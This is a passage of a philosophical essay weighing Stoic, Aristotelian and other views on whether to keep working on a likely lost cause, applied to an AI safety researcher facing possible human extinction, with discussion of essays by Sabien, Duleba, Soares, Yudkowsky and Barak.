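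The most famous Stoic example of a man with a lost cause is Marcus Porcius Cato, who opposed Julius Caesar's rise to power and killed himself in 46 BCE when Caesar had nearly won. In *On Providence* (in *Minor Dialogues, Together With the Dialogue on Clemency*), Seneca says that Jupiter could find no nobler sight on earth than Cato "still standing upright amid the ruins of the commonwealth". He explains that god gives hardship to good people as a general gives the most dangerous missions to his best soldiers, and that nobody can show strength, or even discover that he has it, without something to resist.

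Seneca praises how Cato bore defeat, which gives little guidance about when to keep fighting. By the time of this scene, Cato had stopped trying to save the republic and was arranging for others to escape, which was the useful thing he could still do. Seneca also glorifies Cato's suicide, but it helped nobody, and the case for perseverance does not need it. Seneca's appeal to providence is also risky to borrow. If hardship exists so that good people can prove their courage, the fall of the republic was an opportunity for Cato, which is a strange way to think about a war in which thousands of others died.

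Marcus Aurelius, who ruled the empire that replaced Cato's republic, expected much less of himself. In *The Meditations* (9.29), he tells himself to get moving if he can, not to look round to see whether anyone has noticed, and not to expect Plato's *Republic*, but to be content if the smallest thing goes well. He reflects that even an emperor cannot change what people believe, and that unless their beliefs change, his reforms will only produce slaves who groan while they pretend to obey.

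Small progress in government is worth having, because one fairer judge helps the people in his court even if the empire stays corrupt. It is harder to say what would count as small progress against extinction. A partial solution to a technical problem saves no one unless it makes survival more likely or delays the disaster. The researcher can follow Marcus's advice to be content with small progress, but she still has to ask whether her work has either effect.

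### When effort is wasted

Epicurus, whose school recommended a quiet private life, said the wise man will stay out of politics unless something special calls him in. Zeno said the wise man will take part unless something prevents him. Seneca, in *On Leisure*, observes that many things can count as preventing him. If a state is too rotten to be helped, the wise man will not waste his strength on it. He also will not try if he lacks the influence or the health, just as he would not put to sea in a worn-out ship.

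A good man who withdraws does not stop helping people. Seneca says that a man should be useful to many people if he can, failing that to a few, failing that to his neighbours, and failing that to himself, since by improving himself he prepares to help others. Seneca also says that a man belongs to two commonwealths, the city he was born in and a far larger one that includes all gods and human beings. Zeno and Chrysippus never governed anything, but Seneca thinks they did more for the larger commonwealth as philosophers than they could have by commanding armies.

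Seneca's test for leaving is therefore whether one can still be useful, which is close to asking how much difference one would make by staying. One may still be able to help a state that will probably collapse, so a low chance of survival does not by itself justify the researcher in leaving.

In the last chapter of the essay, Seneca widens the exception until it covers every case. He finds no state that a wise man could tolerate. Athens condemned Socrates, and Carthage was cruel and full of faction. He concludes that everyone needs leisure, because the only thing better than leisure does not exist. Telling people to enter politics but to avoid bad states, he says, is like praising sailing and then forbidding anyone to sail where there are storms. By this reasoning, nobody would have to join an imperfect institution. People who wait for an ideal state will never help an existing one, so Marcus's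 remark about Plato's *Republic* is a fair answer to Seneca.

Seneca had similar doubts about Cato. In Letter 14 of *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, he imagines asking Cato why he joined the civil war between Caesar and Pompey, since freedom had been lost long before and the war would only decide which of them became tyrant. Even in earlier years, Cato could do little except make useless speeches while crowds spat on him and forced him out of the forum. Seneca puts off the general question of whether a wise man should enter politics, but he recommends the example of Stoics who lived privately and framed laws for the whole human race. The previous letter, however, ends by saying that Cato's sword brought him most of his glory. The two judgments are compatible, because a man can bear defeat admirably in a war he should have stayed out of.

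Seneca also defends withdrawal in Letter 14 by writing that the wise man considers the reasons for his actions and not the results, since fortune decides how things turn out. Out of context, this sounds like advice to persevere, but Seneca has just admitted that someone who retires to a quiet life may still come to harm. He replies that she would not have been wrong to retire, any more than a soldier lacks skill because a blow kills him through his armour. He is objecting to judging a decision by its outcome. The results a person could expect beforehand may still be among the reasons for an action.

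Some of the reasons in the letter are less admirable than this. Seneca had served as Nero's adviser, and he spends much of the letter explaining how to avoid powerful men without seeming to avoid them. Fear for one's safety can be a good reason to leave public life, but it also makes it easier to believe that staying would have done no good.

In *On Peace of Mind*, also known as *On Tranquillity*, Seneca argues for a middle course in which a good man retreats slowly, like soldiers who keep their standards and weapons. He reports that the philosopher Athenodorus thought public service the best occupation but too dangerous for honest people, and advised them to retire and teach. Seneca thinks Athenodorus gave in too soon. A man who can't serve in the army can stand for office, and if he has to live as a private citizen, he can plead for others in court. If the authorities silence him, he can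 support people without speaking, and if even the forum is dangerous, he can be a faithful friend and a sober guest at dinner. Seneca suspects that some people who say no useful work is open to them are really refusing any post below consul.

Seneca's example is Socrates in Athens under the Thirty Tyrants, who put thirteen hundred people to death. Even hoping for freedom seemed impossible, but Socrates went about the city comforting its elders and encouraging people who despaired of the republic. Freedom did return after exiled democrats fought their way home in 403 BCE, and Seneca mentions that the free city later executed Socrates. Socrates may have done all he could in his position, but if the exiles had also settled for comforting people, the Thirty might have lasted much longer.

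The advice becomes less helpful when Seneca claims that a good citizen's services are never wasted, because he does good even by his expression and the way he walks. If that counts as service, no effort is useless, and the researcher could stay for years in an office where she achieves nothing. The later chapters of the essay are stricter. Seneca recommends work that one can finish or at least hope to finish, warns against taking on anything from which one is not free to retreat, and even tells people to leave alone whatever is impossible or difficult. That last rule would exclude almost every cause that is probably lost. But he is discussing how to limit desires, and he adds that his advice is for ordinary, imperfect people. A wise man, he says, can march straight at fortune. That exception covers almost nobody, since Seneca says elsewhere in the essay that people have searched for centuries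 without finding a wise man.

### What Chrysippus would do if he knew

All these writers were advising people who could not be certain how things would end. In *Discourses* 2.6, Epictetus quotes Chrysippus as saying that while the future is uncertain, he always holds to whatever is better suited to getting things that accord with nature, such as health, because god gave him the ability to choose them. But if he knew he was fated to be ill, he would seek illness, just as a foot, if it had a mind, would step into the mud.

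Chrysippus thought that each person is part of the universe as a foot is part of a body. A foot considered by itself is better off clean, but as part of a body it may have to walk through mud or be cut off to save the rest. On Klein's reading, health is usually good evidence of what nature requires of Chrysippus, but knowledge of his fate would be better evidence, so he would act on that knowledge instead.

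A Stoic therefore has reason to strive for a preferred indifferent only as long as she does not know that she will fail to get it. The researcher doesn't know this, because a forecast of a 97% chance of failure still leaves the future uncertain. Chrysippus says that he *always* favours the natural things while the future is uncertain, so he would presumably tell her to keep aiming at survival, just as he would if the odds were even.

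If a Stoic should go along with extinction once she is certain that it is part of nature's plan, a 97% probability that it is would seem to give her strong grounds for doing the same. Chrysippus could answer that the forecast depends partly on what she and other people will do. Some people argued that a sick man need not call a doctor, since fate has already settled whether he will recover, and Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. This answer works well enough if her efforts can affect the result. Otherwise the objection remains, and it is a serious one for a believer in providence. People who don't believe in a benevolent plan can reject it, because they have no reason to think that something should happen just because it probably will.

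Chrysippus's remark is about which results to favour, while Seneca's test is about when to leave a particular task, so the researcher can follow both. She can keep wanting humanity to survive, and working for it, while abandoning a project that cannot contribute. She might also accept only part of what Chrysippus says about known fate. If she somehow learned that extinction was unavoidable, she would stop trying to prevent it, but she would have no reason to seek it unless she thought it served some good.

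### The end of the world

Human extinction is a harder case for the Stoics than the fall of a republic, because most of the ways they thought a failed effort could be useful require survivors. Priscus set an example to other Romans, Zeno and Chrysippus wrote for posterity, and even the man who can only improve himself does so partly to help others later. If everyone is going to die, the researcher can still comfort her neighbours, but nobody will survive to learn from her courage.

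According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early Stoics believed that the world ends and forms again in an endless cycle. At intervals the whole universe turns to fire, an event known as the *conflagration*, and then the other elements form again and an ordered world returns. Ancient sources disagree about whether the same people come back or only people exactly like them. Some Stoics, including Panaetius in the second century BCE, rejected the doctrine.

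Stoics who believed in the conflagration thought that what mattered most would survive it. The Stoics identified god with an intelligent fire or breath that shapes the world from within, and compared this fire to a seed containing everything that will later develop. Michael J. White, a scholar quoted in the blog post *on Stoic physics/cosmology* (2007), writes that during the conflagration god may be regarded as existing completely "in himself". The reason that governs the universe therefore survives, along with its plan. Marcus Aurelius tells himself that loss is nothing but change and that universal nature delights in change. In *On Providence*, Seneca adds that being swept away together with the universe is a great consolation, because the same law binds the gods.

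Seneca's consolation is the least convincing of these. A drowning passenger is no better off because the whole ship is sinking, and he is much worse off if his children are aboard. The idea of renewal is more consoling, since it means that no loss is final. But if each world exactly repeats the last, someone who fails to prevent a catastrophe in this one will fail in all of them.

The Stoics Zeno and Chrysippus expected the world to burn in a conflagration, but they still told people to enter politics. A catastrophe that human beings bring on themselves is a different event from the conflagration. By Chrysippus's rule, a Stoic who did not know whether such a catastrophe was fated would have had to resist it. His belief that the world would be renewed would have helped him mainly after he had failed.

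Few people today expect a divine fire to bring humanity back, and the American philosopher Lawrence Becker tried to work out what remains of Stoicism without such beliefs. In *A New Stoicism*, Becker (2017) asks what Stoic ethics would be like now if the school had survived and had coped with modern philosophy and experimental science. The book is a significantly revised edition of his 1998 original (APA Blog, *Why Stoicism Is Being Updated*, 2017). He gives up providence and the idea that the universe has a goal, and he interprets the old instruction to follow nature as meaning "follow the facts". According to a summary in course notes from the University of Vermont, he holds that a good life consists in being excellent as a human being, and that virtue consists in doing what practical reason recommends, given the facts about the natural world.

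This theory gives no general instruction to fight on or to withdraw. According to the Vermont notes, whether adventure or "colorless caution" is appropriate depends on a person's natural endowments and circumstances. Membership of an institution such as Priscus's Senate creates requirements, but a moral verdict must also take everything else into account. Becker denies that following the facts is either fatalism or romantic heroism. The researcher would be a fatalist if she treated a 3% chance as no chance, and a romantic hero if she stayed with a project after learning that it could not help.

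The theory offers less comfort about extinction. It implies that she will have lived well if she reasons and acts well for as long as she lives, but it gives her no grounds to believe that the catastrophe served a purpose or that the world will begin again. *How To Be A Stoic by Massimo Pigliucci*, a Philosophy Now review of another secular Stoic's book, asks whether anything is lost when Stoic ethics is detached from the wider Stoic view of the world. Detaching it does remove the consolation that the wider view offered for universal destruction.

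For someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, this may be an advantage. An ancient Stoic would have had to accept extinction, if it came, as part of Zeus's plan. A follower of Becker can call it a disaster, but she then needs to explain why it is one. She might answer that human excellence is what matters and that extinction would leave none of it in the world. She would then have to give up the old doctrine that virtue gains nothing by lasting longer, as well as providence. The Vermont notes raise the related problem of how facts about nature can show what anyone ought to do once nature has no purpose.

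## AI safety writers who define success as doing one's best

A secular Stoic who calls extinction a disaster still has to live with expecting it. In *A Way To Be Okay*, Duncan Sabien (2023) explains how he lives with that expectation. He thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child turns twelve, and overwhelmingly likely that nothing he tries will prevent it. He says he is still all right, and that he got there without deceiving himself.

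### Sabien's argument

Sabien begins with fabricated options, which are courses of action that people imagine were open to them but never were. Someone who collapses after months of hard work may blame herself for not doing more, even though she was already at her limit. In his view she has not failed, because leaving out a step she could not take is not a failure. He grants that some people could have done more and chose not to. He also says that many people need the opposite lesson, because they blame everything on circumstances and need to recognize their own power to choose.

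This advice is safest when applied to the past. Once the week is over, the researcher gains nothing by torturing herself about work she was too ill to do. When she plans next week, however, she doesn't know which options are fabricated, and she may reject a plan as impossible only because it is unfamiliar.

Sabien next draws on his experience advising middle school students. A child who will feel settled only when her parents admit they were unfair has made her "victory conditions" depend on other people, and stubborn parents can keep her unhappy for years. Sabien says many children are surprised to learn they can choose a different benchmark. The advice suits the child because she wanted the admission mainly for her own peace of mind. The researcher has other reasons for wanting humanity to survive. She can change what she needs in order to feel all right, but redefining success won't prevent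 the catastrophe. Sabien seems to agree, since he writes of an *emotional* victory condition.

Sabien then asks what a person should identify with. He has been a schoolteacher, and during the pandemic he disappeared into the wilderness with a group of AI researchers, but he doesn't feel that he changed direction. He compares himself to an equation, which stays the same even when different inputs give different answers. In his case, the habit of picking the best available option by his own values stays the same. Someone who identifies with that habit can lose a project or a career without feeling that she has lost herself.

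Sabien also argues that good things count even if they don't last. Girls in Afghanistan went to school for nearly twenty years before the Taliban returned in 2021, and their lives were better in those years. He declines to say whether the occupation was worth it. This argument is about results, and it matters to anyone working on a cause that is probably lost. If the researcher's work only postponed a catastrophe by five years, eight billion people would still have lived those years.

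The last premise is a theory of psychology that Sabien calls somewhat obscure. It holds that people are all right only to the extent that they have a plan and expect it to work, and that otherwise they become depressed, frantic or self-deceiving. On this theory, a pessimist whose plan requires being alive in thirty years will not be all right. Sabien's solution is to plan to do the best he can with what he has, which he can expect to carry out. He calls this "a sort of Stoic mentality". He offers no evidence for the theory, and without it his argument shows only that people can adopt such a plan, not that they need one.

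Sabien thinks human extinction would be bad, whereas an ancient Stoic would have said that it is not really bad and that his distress contained a false judgment. Sabien calls the end of the species a very large tragedy and says he has grieved over it; he claims only that it "can't quite cut at the core" of a person who has done her best. Much like Irwin's archer, he cares about the target as well as the shot, so he still has strong reason to prevent the catastrophe. He defends his attitude partly by its results, since he thinks that if his composure depended on humanity's survival, he would be erratic, perhaps hopelessly depressed, and less useful.

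Sabien says that actually trying is under his control. Epictetus would have said that most of what trying involves, such as health and concentration, is not. Sabien can answer that he means the best he can do *given* what he has, so a fever that worsens his performance also lowers the standard. But then nobody can see exactly where the standard lies, so an anxious person may never feel sure that she met it and a complacent one will always feel sure.

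### Grief, other work and mood

Gretta Duleba wrote *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) as a companion essay, in collaboration with Sabien. She is a relationship and sex counselor with three children, and she fears their lives may be cut short. She divides problems into those that call for action and those that call for acceptance. She puts the great catastrophes mostly in the second group, since even a leading AI researcher will not save everyone alone.

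For Duleba, acceptance includes grief. She pictures in detail the future she used to expect, then reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. She compares it with the world she now believes she is in and lets the anger and fear rise until they pass. Afterwards she drinks some water and rests. She repeats this from time to time, because nobody absorbs a loss of that size at once. One commenter was closer to the ancient Stoics. He argued that radical acceptance makes grief unnecessary, though he warned against accepting so much that one never acts. Another had read both essays and was still not okay, and he envied his wife, who as far as he knew had never heard of any of this.

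Duleba says that a frightened person should "maybe" work on AI safety herself, and gives her readers permission to do something unrelated. She hopes that her own counselling makes the world a little more worth saving. A follower of Epictetus could also tell a safety researcher to leave the field, but for a different reason. Deliberation is up to the researcher, so doing her best includes asking whether her effort could achieve anything. If she thinks carefully and finds no way to make progress, she should move to a cause where she can. Duleba's permission covers even people who could help but would rather not. That is reasonable in an essay about coping, but it doesn't help someone decide where she would be most useful.

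Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute advises people to stop basing how grim they feel on how bad the world is. A person has perhaps a dozen degrees of grimness, and if she matched them to the suffering of billions, she would always be at the maximum. Grimness is useful when it helps her concentrate on a hard task, and she can go on a picnic when the task is done. In *there is no try*, Soares suggests giving up the word "try" for a few weeks, because someone who is "trying to solve" a mathematical problem already has failure in mind. She could instead say that she is following one promising line, has two more to follow after it, and will then ask for help.

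Sabien thinks his own approach is not far from Soares's. The two may well feel much the same from day to day, but Soares's standard of success is harsher. In *How We Will Be Measured (abridged)* (2019), a speech for a winter solstice gathering, he tells his listeners that they will be measured "only by what actually happens", with no extra points for persuasive reasons why they could have done nothing more. The researcher will probably fail by that standard, and the advice about mood has to make this bearable. For someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, the standard has the advantage of giving her less reason to prepare excuses, since she gets no credit for them.

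In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests another way Sabien's approach could go wrong. Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, says he stays sane partly by remembering that the end of the world is not about him. He recalls someone who expected to build a general artificial intelligence years before deep learning and who, after talking to him, began to agonise over having nearly destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this person had merely found a new way to be the subject of the story. Sabien's comfort also rests on a fact about himself, that he is the type of person who does what he can. Yudkowsky too relies partly on self-image, since he adds that going mad would be a cliché and beneath his dignity. One commenter objected that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. A researcher has to learn that by looking at the problem, because it can't be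 learned from either self-image.

### Giving up too early

Sorting problems by whether we can control them gives people a motive to sort them wrongly. If a researcher need not be troubled by what she can't control, she will feel better as soon as she decides that a hard problem is beyond her control. That decision is also easy to make, because it doesn't require her to believe that nobody could solve the problem, as calling it impossible would.

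Wrongly deciding that nothing can be done is more dangerous when other people suffer the consequences. A man who decides that nothing will help his bad back is reminded of it every morning, and will probably see another doctor eventually. If he decides that he can do nothing about a contaminated well in another country, he may never think of it again, although the people who drink from it are still ill. Someone who gives up on preventing a future catastrophe gets no reminder until it is too late to act.

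Yudkowsky gives a further reason to distrust the verdict in a passage quoted by Scammell and DivineMango (2022) in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of advice for people worried about AI. Someone confused about a field can't think of a single solution to its problems, so they look impossible to her, but a few years of work may clear up the confusion. "But if something seems impossible, you won't try", he adds, so she never does the work that would have changed her mind.

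This objection doesn't apply to Epictetus, because he didn't use control to decide what to work on. Under his division, curing a cold is no more up to a doctor than curing a cancer, so a doctor who abandons the cancer patient for that reason should also abandon the patient with a cold. The objection does apply to modern readers who treat the division as a list of which problems to drop, and Duleba's essay makes it easy to use the division that way.

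The objection applies only partly to Sabien. He still believes that the loss would be terrible, which gives him a reason to look again, and he promises to make and find opportunities instead of waiting for them. His remarks on fabricated options are more open to the objection, since a tired person can call almost any demanding plan fabricated. Trials of Stoic training could test how often this happens, but the objection itself rests on introspection.

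### Influence in degrees

The natural reply is that control comes in degrees and nobody has to sort things into two groups. A host of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast raised this in *#20 Bernardo Bolaños and Jorge Luis Morton*, an interview with two Mexican scholars who wrote *On Singularity and the Stoics* for the journal *AI and Ethics*. Bolaños summed up the Stoic point about AI as not wasting energy on "what you can't dictate". The host answered that he couldn't dictate his health but could influence it by not smoking, and asked whether he should then not concentrate on his health.

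The host had asked why a person should ignore what she can influence but not dictate. Bolaños took this for the old argument that fate makes calling a doctor pointless. He gave much the same answer as Chrysippus, and added that regulation and research can likewise affect how AI turns out. This is true, but the host had never suggested that his actions were useless, and the reply implies that a person shouldn't ignore what she can influence. Bolaños had already stretched the principle by counting "the governance we build" among the things in our control, whereas Epictetus counted even holding public office among the things outside it.

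The two guests also disagreed about the danger. Bolaños thought fears of superintelligence were a call to action, and cited warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Morton thought superintelligence was only a possibility, and had some sympathy with critics who say that language models only predict the next word. Both wanted people to prepare for it. The Stoic division could not have settled their disagreement, because it can't be used to judge how likely anything is.

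Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and teaches computer science at Harvard, writes in *You will be OK* that if some probability *X* of doom is beyond a person's control, she should concentrate on the remaining 1 − *X*, "that you control". But she doesn't control all of the remainder. If the volunteer's search raises the hiker's chance of surviving the storm from 1% to 6%, and can only help, then in 94 cases out of 100 he dies whether or not she searches, in one he survives either way, and in the other five he survives only if she searches. To decide whether to search, she needs to know the probability of those five cases, which is neither *X* nor 1 − *X*.

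Barak writes more about worry than about choice, and his advice on worry is sensible. He says people should wear seat belts and then stop thinking about crashes. Even people whose job is to reduce the risk from AI, as his partly is, should not spend all their time worrying about it, because they will do the job worse. He also recommends living day to day on the assumption that one will be OK, partly because he thinks this is the most likely outcome. The researcher doesn't think it is, so she can take his advice about worry but not his assumption. When deciding how much to save for retirement, for example, she should use her real forecast.

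Thinking of influence in degrees mainly helps to correct Duleba's division into two groups. A career that made a tiny difference to humanity's chance of survival would ordinarily go under "can't control", however many lives it could be expected to save. Thinking in degrees helps less with the motive for giving up. Someone who wants to be rid of a problem can estimate her influence at nearly nothing instead of nothing and feel just as relieved, though a colleague can at least dispute her estimate.

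Degrees of influence also can't give anyone the security that Sabien wants, since a person who partly controls a result can still fail to get it. He can keep both ideas by using estimates of influence to choose what to do and the stricter division to decide afterwards what to blame himself for.

### Best at what?

Long before Sabien wrote, Yudkowsky attacked the ideal of doing one's best in *Trying to Try*, writing "Don't try your best. Win, or fail. There is no best". A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Trying to Try*, which dates the essay to October 2008, says that people who try to try put in much less work than people who simply try. The summary gives no evidence for this psychological claim, but it is plausible. If the researcher's goal is to have done her best at detecting deception in AI systems, a year of long hours may satisfy her. But if she wants to detect deception and her method doesn't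 work, those hours are no reason to stop looking for another one.

A more basic difficulty is that "best" has no meaning until someone specifies a goal. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (2017) illustrates partial control with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. In each state *s* the agent picks an action *a*, and the next state is *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Each state has a reward *R*(*s*). A policy assigns an action to every state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The agent controls its policy but not the probabilities, so it can follow the optimal policy and still end up in a terrible state. The paper argues that nobody should call an agent's behaviour morally wrong because of factors outside its control.

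So far this supports Sabien, since the quality of a policy doesn't depend on luck. But suppose the reward *R* is zero in every state. Every policy then has the same expected total, so the agent does its best whatever it does. The optimal policy excludes some actions only because some states are worth more than others, including states the agent can't be sure of reaching. The ancient Stoics tried to rank states while holding that only virtue is good, and they relied on nature's plan to justify the ranking.

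Sabien says that a world in which humanity survives is better than the one he expects, and his evaluator picks options using values that include this preference. His standard for doing his "best" therefore comes from the value he places on an outcome he can't control, so he doesn't need to appeal to nature's plan. If he treated that outcome as indifferent, he could not keep the same standard of effort.

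Sabien and Yudkowsky still disagree about where to set the standard. Sabien says that "best" must mean a realistic, approximate best, and that any higher bar is a fabricated option. Yudkowsky could reply that people discover what they are capable of by aiming at the result, and that someone who settles on a realistic best beforehand will probably set it too low. That seems right while the researcher's work is still ahead of her, so she should plan the coming month by asking what would most improve the chance that people survive. When the month is over, she can ask Sabien's question, whether she did what she could with what she had. She would be wise to also ask someone who knows her work, because she is a poor judge of her own limits.

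## Virtue-based reasons that do not need Stoic doctrine

Aristotle thought that acting well was worthwhile in itself, but also that a good person could lose things that really mattered. He could therefore have agreed with Duncan Sabien that human extinction would be a tragedy even for people who had done their best, whereas the ancient Stoics could not. Nobody needs to believe in Zeus's plan to accept Aristotle's view. But a person can act well without achieving anything, so this view might give the researcher a reason to make a noble gesture without giving her any reason to do her work.

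### Aristotle on misfortune

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 335 BCE, Aristotle says people would choose each of the virtues even if nothing resulted from it. They also choose the virtues for the sake of happiness, by which he means a whole life of acting well. Bad luck can damage such a life, because many fine actions require friends, money or political power. He also thinks someone whose good children have died is unlikely to be happy.

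Aristotle's example is Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life and lost nearly everything in old age. Great misfortunes, Aristotle says, "crush and maim happiness" because they hurt and stop people from doing things. Nobility still shines through if a person bears them calmly out of greatness of soul, and not because he has stopped feeling pain. A good man in Priam's position will never be miserable, since he will never do anything hateful or mean, but he will not be blessed either. If he recovers his happiness at all, it will take a long time and many successes.

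Aristotle compares the good man to a general who makes the best use of the army he has. That sounds like Sabien's plan to do the best he can with what he has, but a general also wants to win. Victory is the goal of strategy, and Aristotle ranks such goals above the actions that aim at them. So a general who commands brilliantly and loses has done something admirable but failed to get something more valuable.

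The researcher's patience and honesty in running an experiment can likewise be worth something even if the catastrophe happens anyway. But they do not make up for the loss, just as the good conduct of rescuers would not justify letting a city drown.

### Courage without hope of safety

Aristotle's brave man faces danger because it is noble to do so and shameful not to. He can therefore stand firm without expecting to survive, and Aristotle contrasts him with people who cannot. Professional soldiers fight well while they have the advantage, but they are the first to run when the enemy outnumbers them, whereas citizen soldiers once died at their posts at the temple of Hermes. Sanguine people are confident because they have often won, but they run when things go badly. A researcher who could work only while she expected to succeed would have the same weakness.

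A brave person doesn't have to care less about what she may lose. Aristotle says that the better and happier a man is, the more the thought of death will pain him, because he knows he has the most to live for. He grants that less brave men, who have nothing else of value, may make the best soldiers.

Courage in the full sense also requires an opportunity to act. Aristotle says that the brave man in a storm at sea is unafraid, although he has given up hope of safety and hates the thought of dying this way. But people show courage where they can use their prowess or where death is noble, and a drowning passenger has neither opportunity. If the researcher's work might help, she is like a soldier at a post worth defending. If it can't, she is like the passenger, and Aristotle's remarks on courage may help her face the end but give her no reason to keep working.

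Comparing her to a soldier slightly overstates the courage her work takes. A soldier who stands his ground gives up a chance of safety, whereas she would be in as much danger from a catastrophe if she quit. By working, she risks some wasted years and a great deal of disappointment, so she needs perseverance more than battlefield courage.

### Loyalty after a defeat

The American philosopher Josiah Royce thought that defeat could strengthen devotion to a cause. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), he describes loyalty as giving oneself to a cause that unites many lives, such as a family, a country or a science. He claims that loyalty never reaches its highest level without grief. His main example is ancient Israel. Its tribes were united only briefly, under David and Solomon, but the prophets turned the memory of that lost kingdom into a hope that righteousness would triumph everywhere.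 The first Christians, he says, founded their church on a similar loyalty after losing their master.

According to Royce, people who remain loyal after a defeat see that nothing they can do today will be enough, so they begin to plan for the distant future. Their grief becomes a sense of what they need to find or rebuild. They imagine the victory to come, and their loyalty makes them insist on visions they can act on. They also learn from defeat whether they had really given themselves to the cause or had felt only "a mere flare of sanguine emotion", the fault Aristotle found in his overconfident soldiers.

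The loyalty Royce describes is practical, and he says it can produce new plans, conspiracies and political organisations. He mentions the Irish and the Poles, who had no states of their own when he was writing but gained them within fifteen years. A researcher with this kind of loyalty would respond to the defeat of a safety bill by drafting a better one.

But the Irish and the Poles survived their defeats and could try again. Royce tells the followers of a lost cause to work for "whole ages and aeons of time", which nobody can do after human extinction. His argument can help the researcher through setbacks before a catastrophe, when people can still learn from them, but it does not explain why she should continue if the next defeat will be the last.

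Royce also recommends deliberately using defeat to idealise a cause, which is dangerous advice. White Southerners in his own country had idealised the defeated Confederacy in a myth they called the Lost Cause, which played down slavery. Grief can deepen loyalty to a bad cause as easily as to a good one. On a smaller scale, it could make the researcher more attached to a method that has failed.

Royce partly answers this. He says people may break a tie when keeping it would betray the wider cause of loyalty, and that someone who then keeps the tie out of mere convention is disloyal. So a researcher who is loyal to preventing the catastrophe rather than to her own method has a reason to abandon the method when it does not work.

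A friend wrote to Royce that devotion could not be the ultimate good, because "The port gives value to the courses steering for it". Royce agreed, saying that a loyal man benefits from his service only because he believes the cause is good apart from that service, and that if he found he had served a phantom, he would think his efforts had been in vain. Royce then argued that causes belong to a consciousness higher than any human one. Few readers today will accept that, but they can accept his friend's point without it. The researcher's loyalty is admirable largely because the people she wants to protect matter, so it would make no sense for her to value the loyalty and stop caring what happened to them.

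### Protest and taking sides

Some actions seem worthwhile even when nobody expects them to help. Thomas Hill's *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979, reprinted 1991) is about people who denounce an injustice even though the wrongdoers will not listen and the protest may do as much harm as good. Some observers say one cannot stand silently by. Others call such protests foolish and suspect the protester of self-righteously wanting to be, or to look, morally pure.

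Hill defends some of these protests because they can dissociate a person from a wrong. Suppose a club votes to exclude Jews, and a member who opposed the rule resigns. The club keeps the rule but no longer acts in her name. *Desert and Dissociation*, a later paper on punishment, examines the related intuition that people become complicit in a wrong if they fail to give the wrongdoer what he deserves.

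If the researcher works for a company that she thinks is recklessly building dangerous systems, Hill's argument gives her a reason to object or resign. It gives her no reason to do technical work after she leaves, since by leaving she has already dissociated herself from the company. It may even give her a reason to leave the job in which she would do the most good, if she can make the company's systems safer only by staying. Nor does the argument apply to someone who never had any connection with the company, since she has nothing to dissociate herself from.

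The American philosopher Robert Adams offers a broader reason in *Symbolic Value* (1997), an essay that shares its title with a chapter of his book *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He begins with Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian who had publicly opposed the Nazis in the 1930s. On 17 June 1940, Bonhoeffer was in a seaside café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. People jumped up and sang, and Bonhoeffer gave the Hitler salute. He whispered to Bethge to raise his arm too, and later told him that they would now have to run risks for very different things, not for that salute. Bonhoeffer was turning from protest to conspiracy, and the Nazis later executed him for his part in a plot to kill Hitler.

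Adams does not blame Bonhoeffer, but he would like the story better without the salute. He thinks a silent protest in the café would have done no good but would still have been admirable, because a major part of virtue is being for the good and against the bad. People can be against the whole of an evil such as Nazism only through words and other symbols. Someone who hides her loyalties for long enough may also begin to wonder whether she still has them. Flowers from friends may cheer up a sick man, but only because they show that his friends are for him.

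Adams admits that the complaint that this reason is selfish has some merit. He says it would be selfish always to put what one's life expresses above its consequences. But people also care what others are for and against, because it affects whom they can have as friends and allies. The salute may have been a stain on Bonhoeffer, but it also disappointed Bethge.

Adams thinks that a realistic chance of achieving a significant good or preventing a significant evil should usually matter more to a person than a purely symbolic act. If Bonhoeffer could have ensured the overthrow of the regime by posing as a Nazi, he would have been irresponsible to refuse the salute. If nobody in Germany had any hope of resisting, refusing it might have been the best thing he could do. Adams suspects that the real situation was closer to hopeless than Bonhoeffer could believe. He still does not conclude that Bonhoeffer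 should have refused the salute, because joining a conspiracy is also a way of being against an evil regime, even for someone who knows that the conspiracy is hopeless.

Adams therefore gives the researcher a reason to work that does not make her work just another gesture. People who hate a tyrant want to be rid of him, so the conspirators could not have expressed their hatred of Hitler by knowingly building a bomb that could not explode. In the same way, the researcher can express her concern for other people through her work only if she is really trying to protect them, which means choosing the project that would help them most. Someone certain of failure is in a stranger position. Aristotle says that people can wish for the impossible but cannot choose it, so a conspirator who knew that the plot would fail could wish for Hitler's fall but choose only to resist.

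Adams finds a more thorough way of detaching action from results in the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture that teaches readers to give up the fruits of action and offer whatever they do to God. A believer can find meaning in this when she has no practical hope left. But if she can offer anything she does, including eating, the offering gives her no reason to choose work that might prevent a catastrophe over work that can't. Adams warns worshippers not to let symbols replace the concrete good they can do.

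He leaves it unclear how large a chance has to be before it is realistic. He says reasoning about consequences is useful only when a person can estimate probabilities fairly reliably and has a significant chance of substantially improving the outcome. The researcher may well meet neither condition. Still, most parents of a dying child would try a safe treatment that worked one time in fifty before settling for flowers and prayers, and a low chance can be realistic enough when the stakes are that high. It is harder to say what someone should do out of love if the chance were one in a hundred thousand.

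### The character of humanity

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to human survival, applies the language of virtue to humanity as a whole. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) that Anders Sandberg quotes in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025), Ord treats humanity as a single agent made up of everyone who ever lives, and likens it to an adolescent who is gaining power but is still unwise in many ways. Humanity could then be prudent or reckless, patient or impatient, in how it treats dangers to its future. Ord says one could give these traits fundamental moral significance or simply use them to diagnose weaknesses and suggest remedies.

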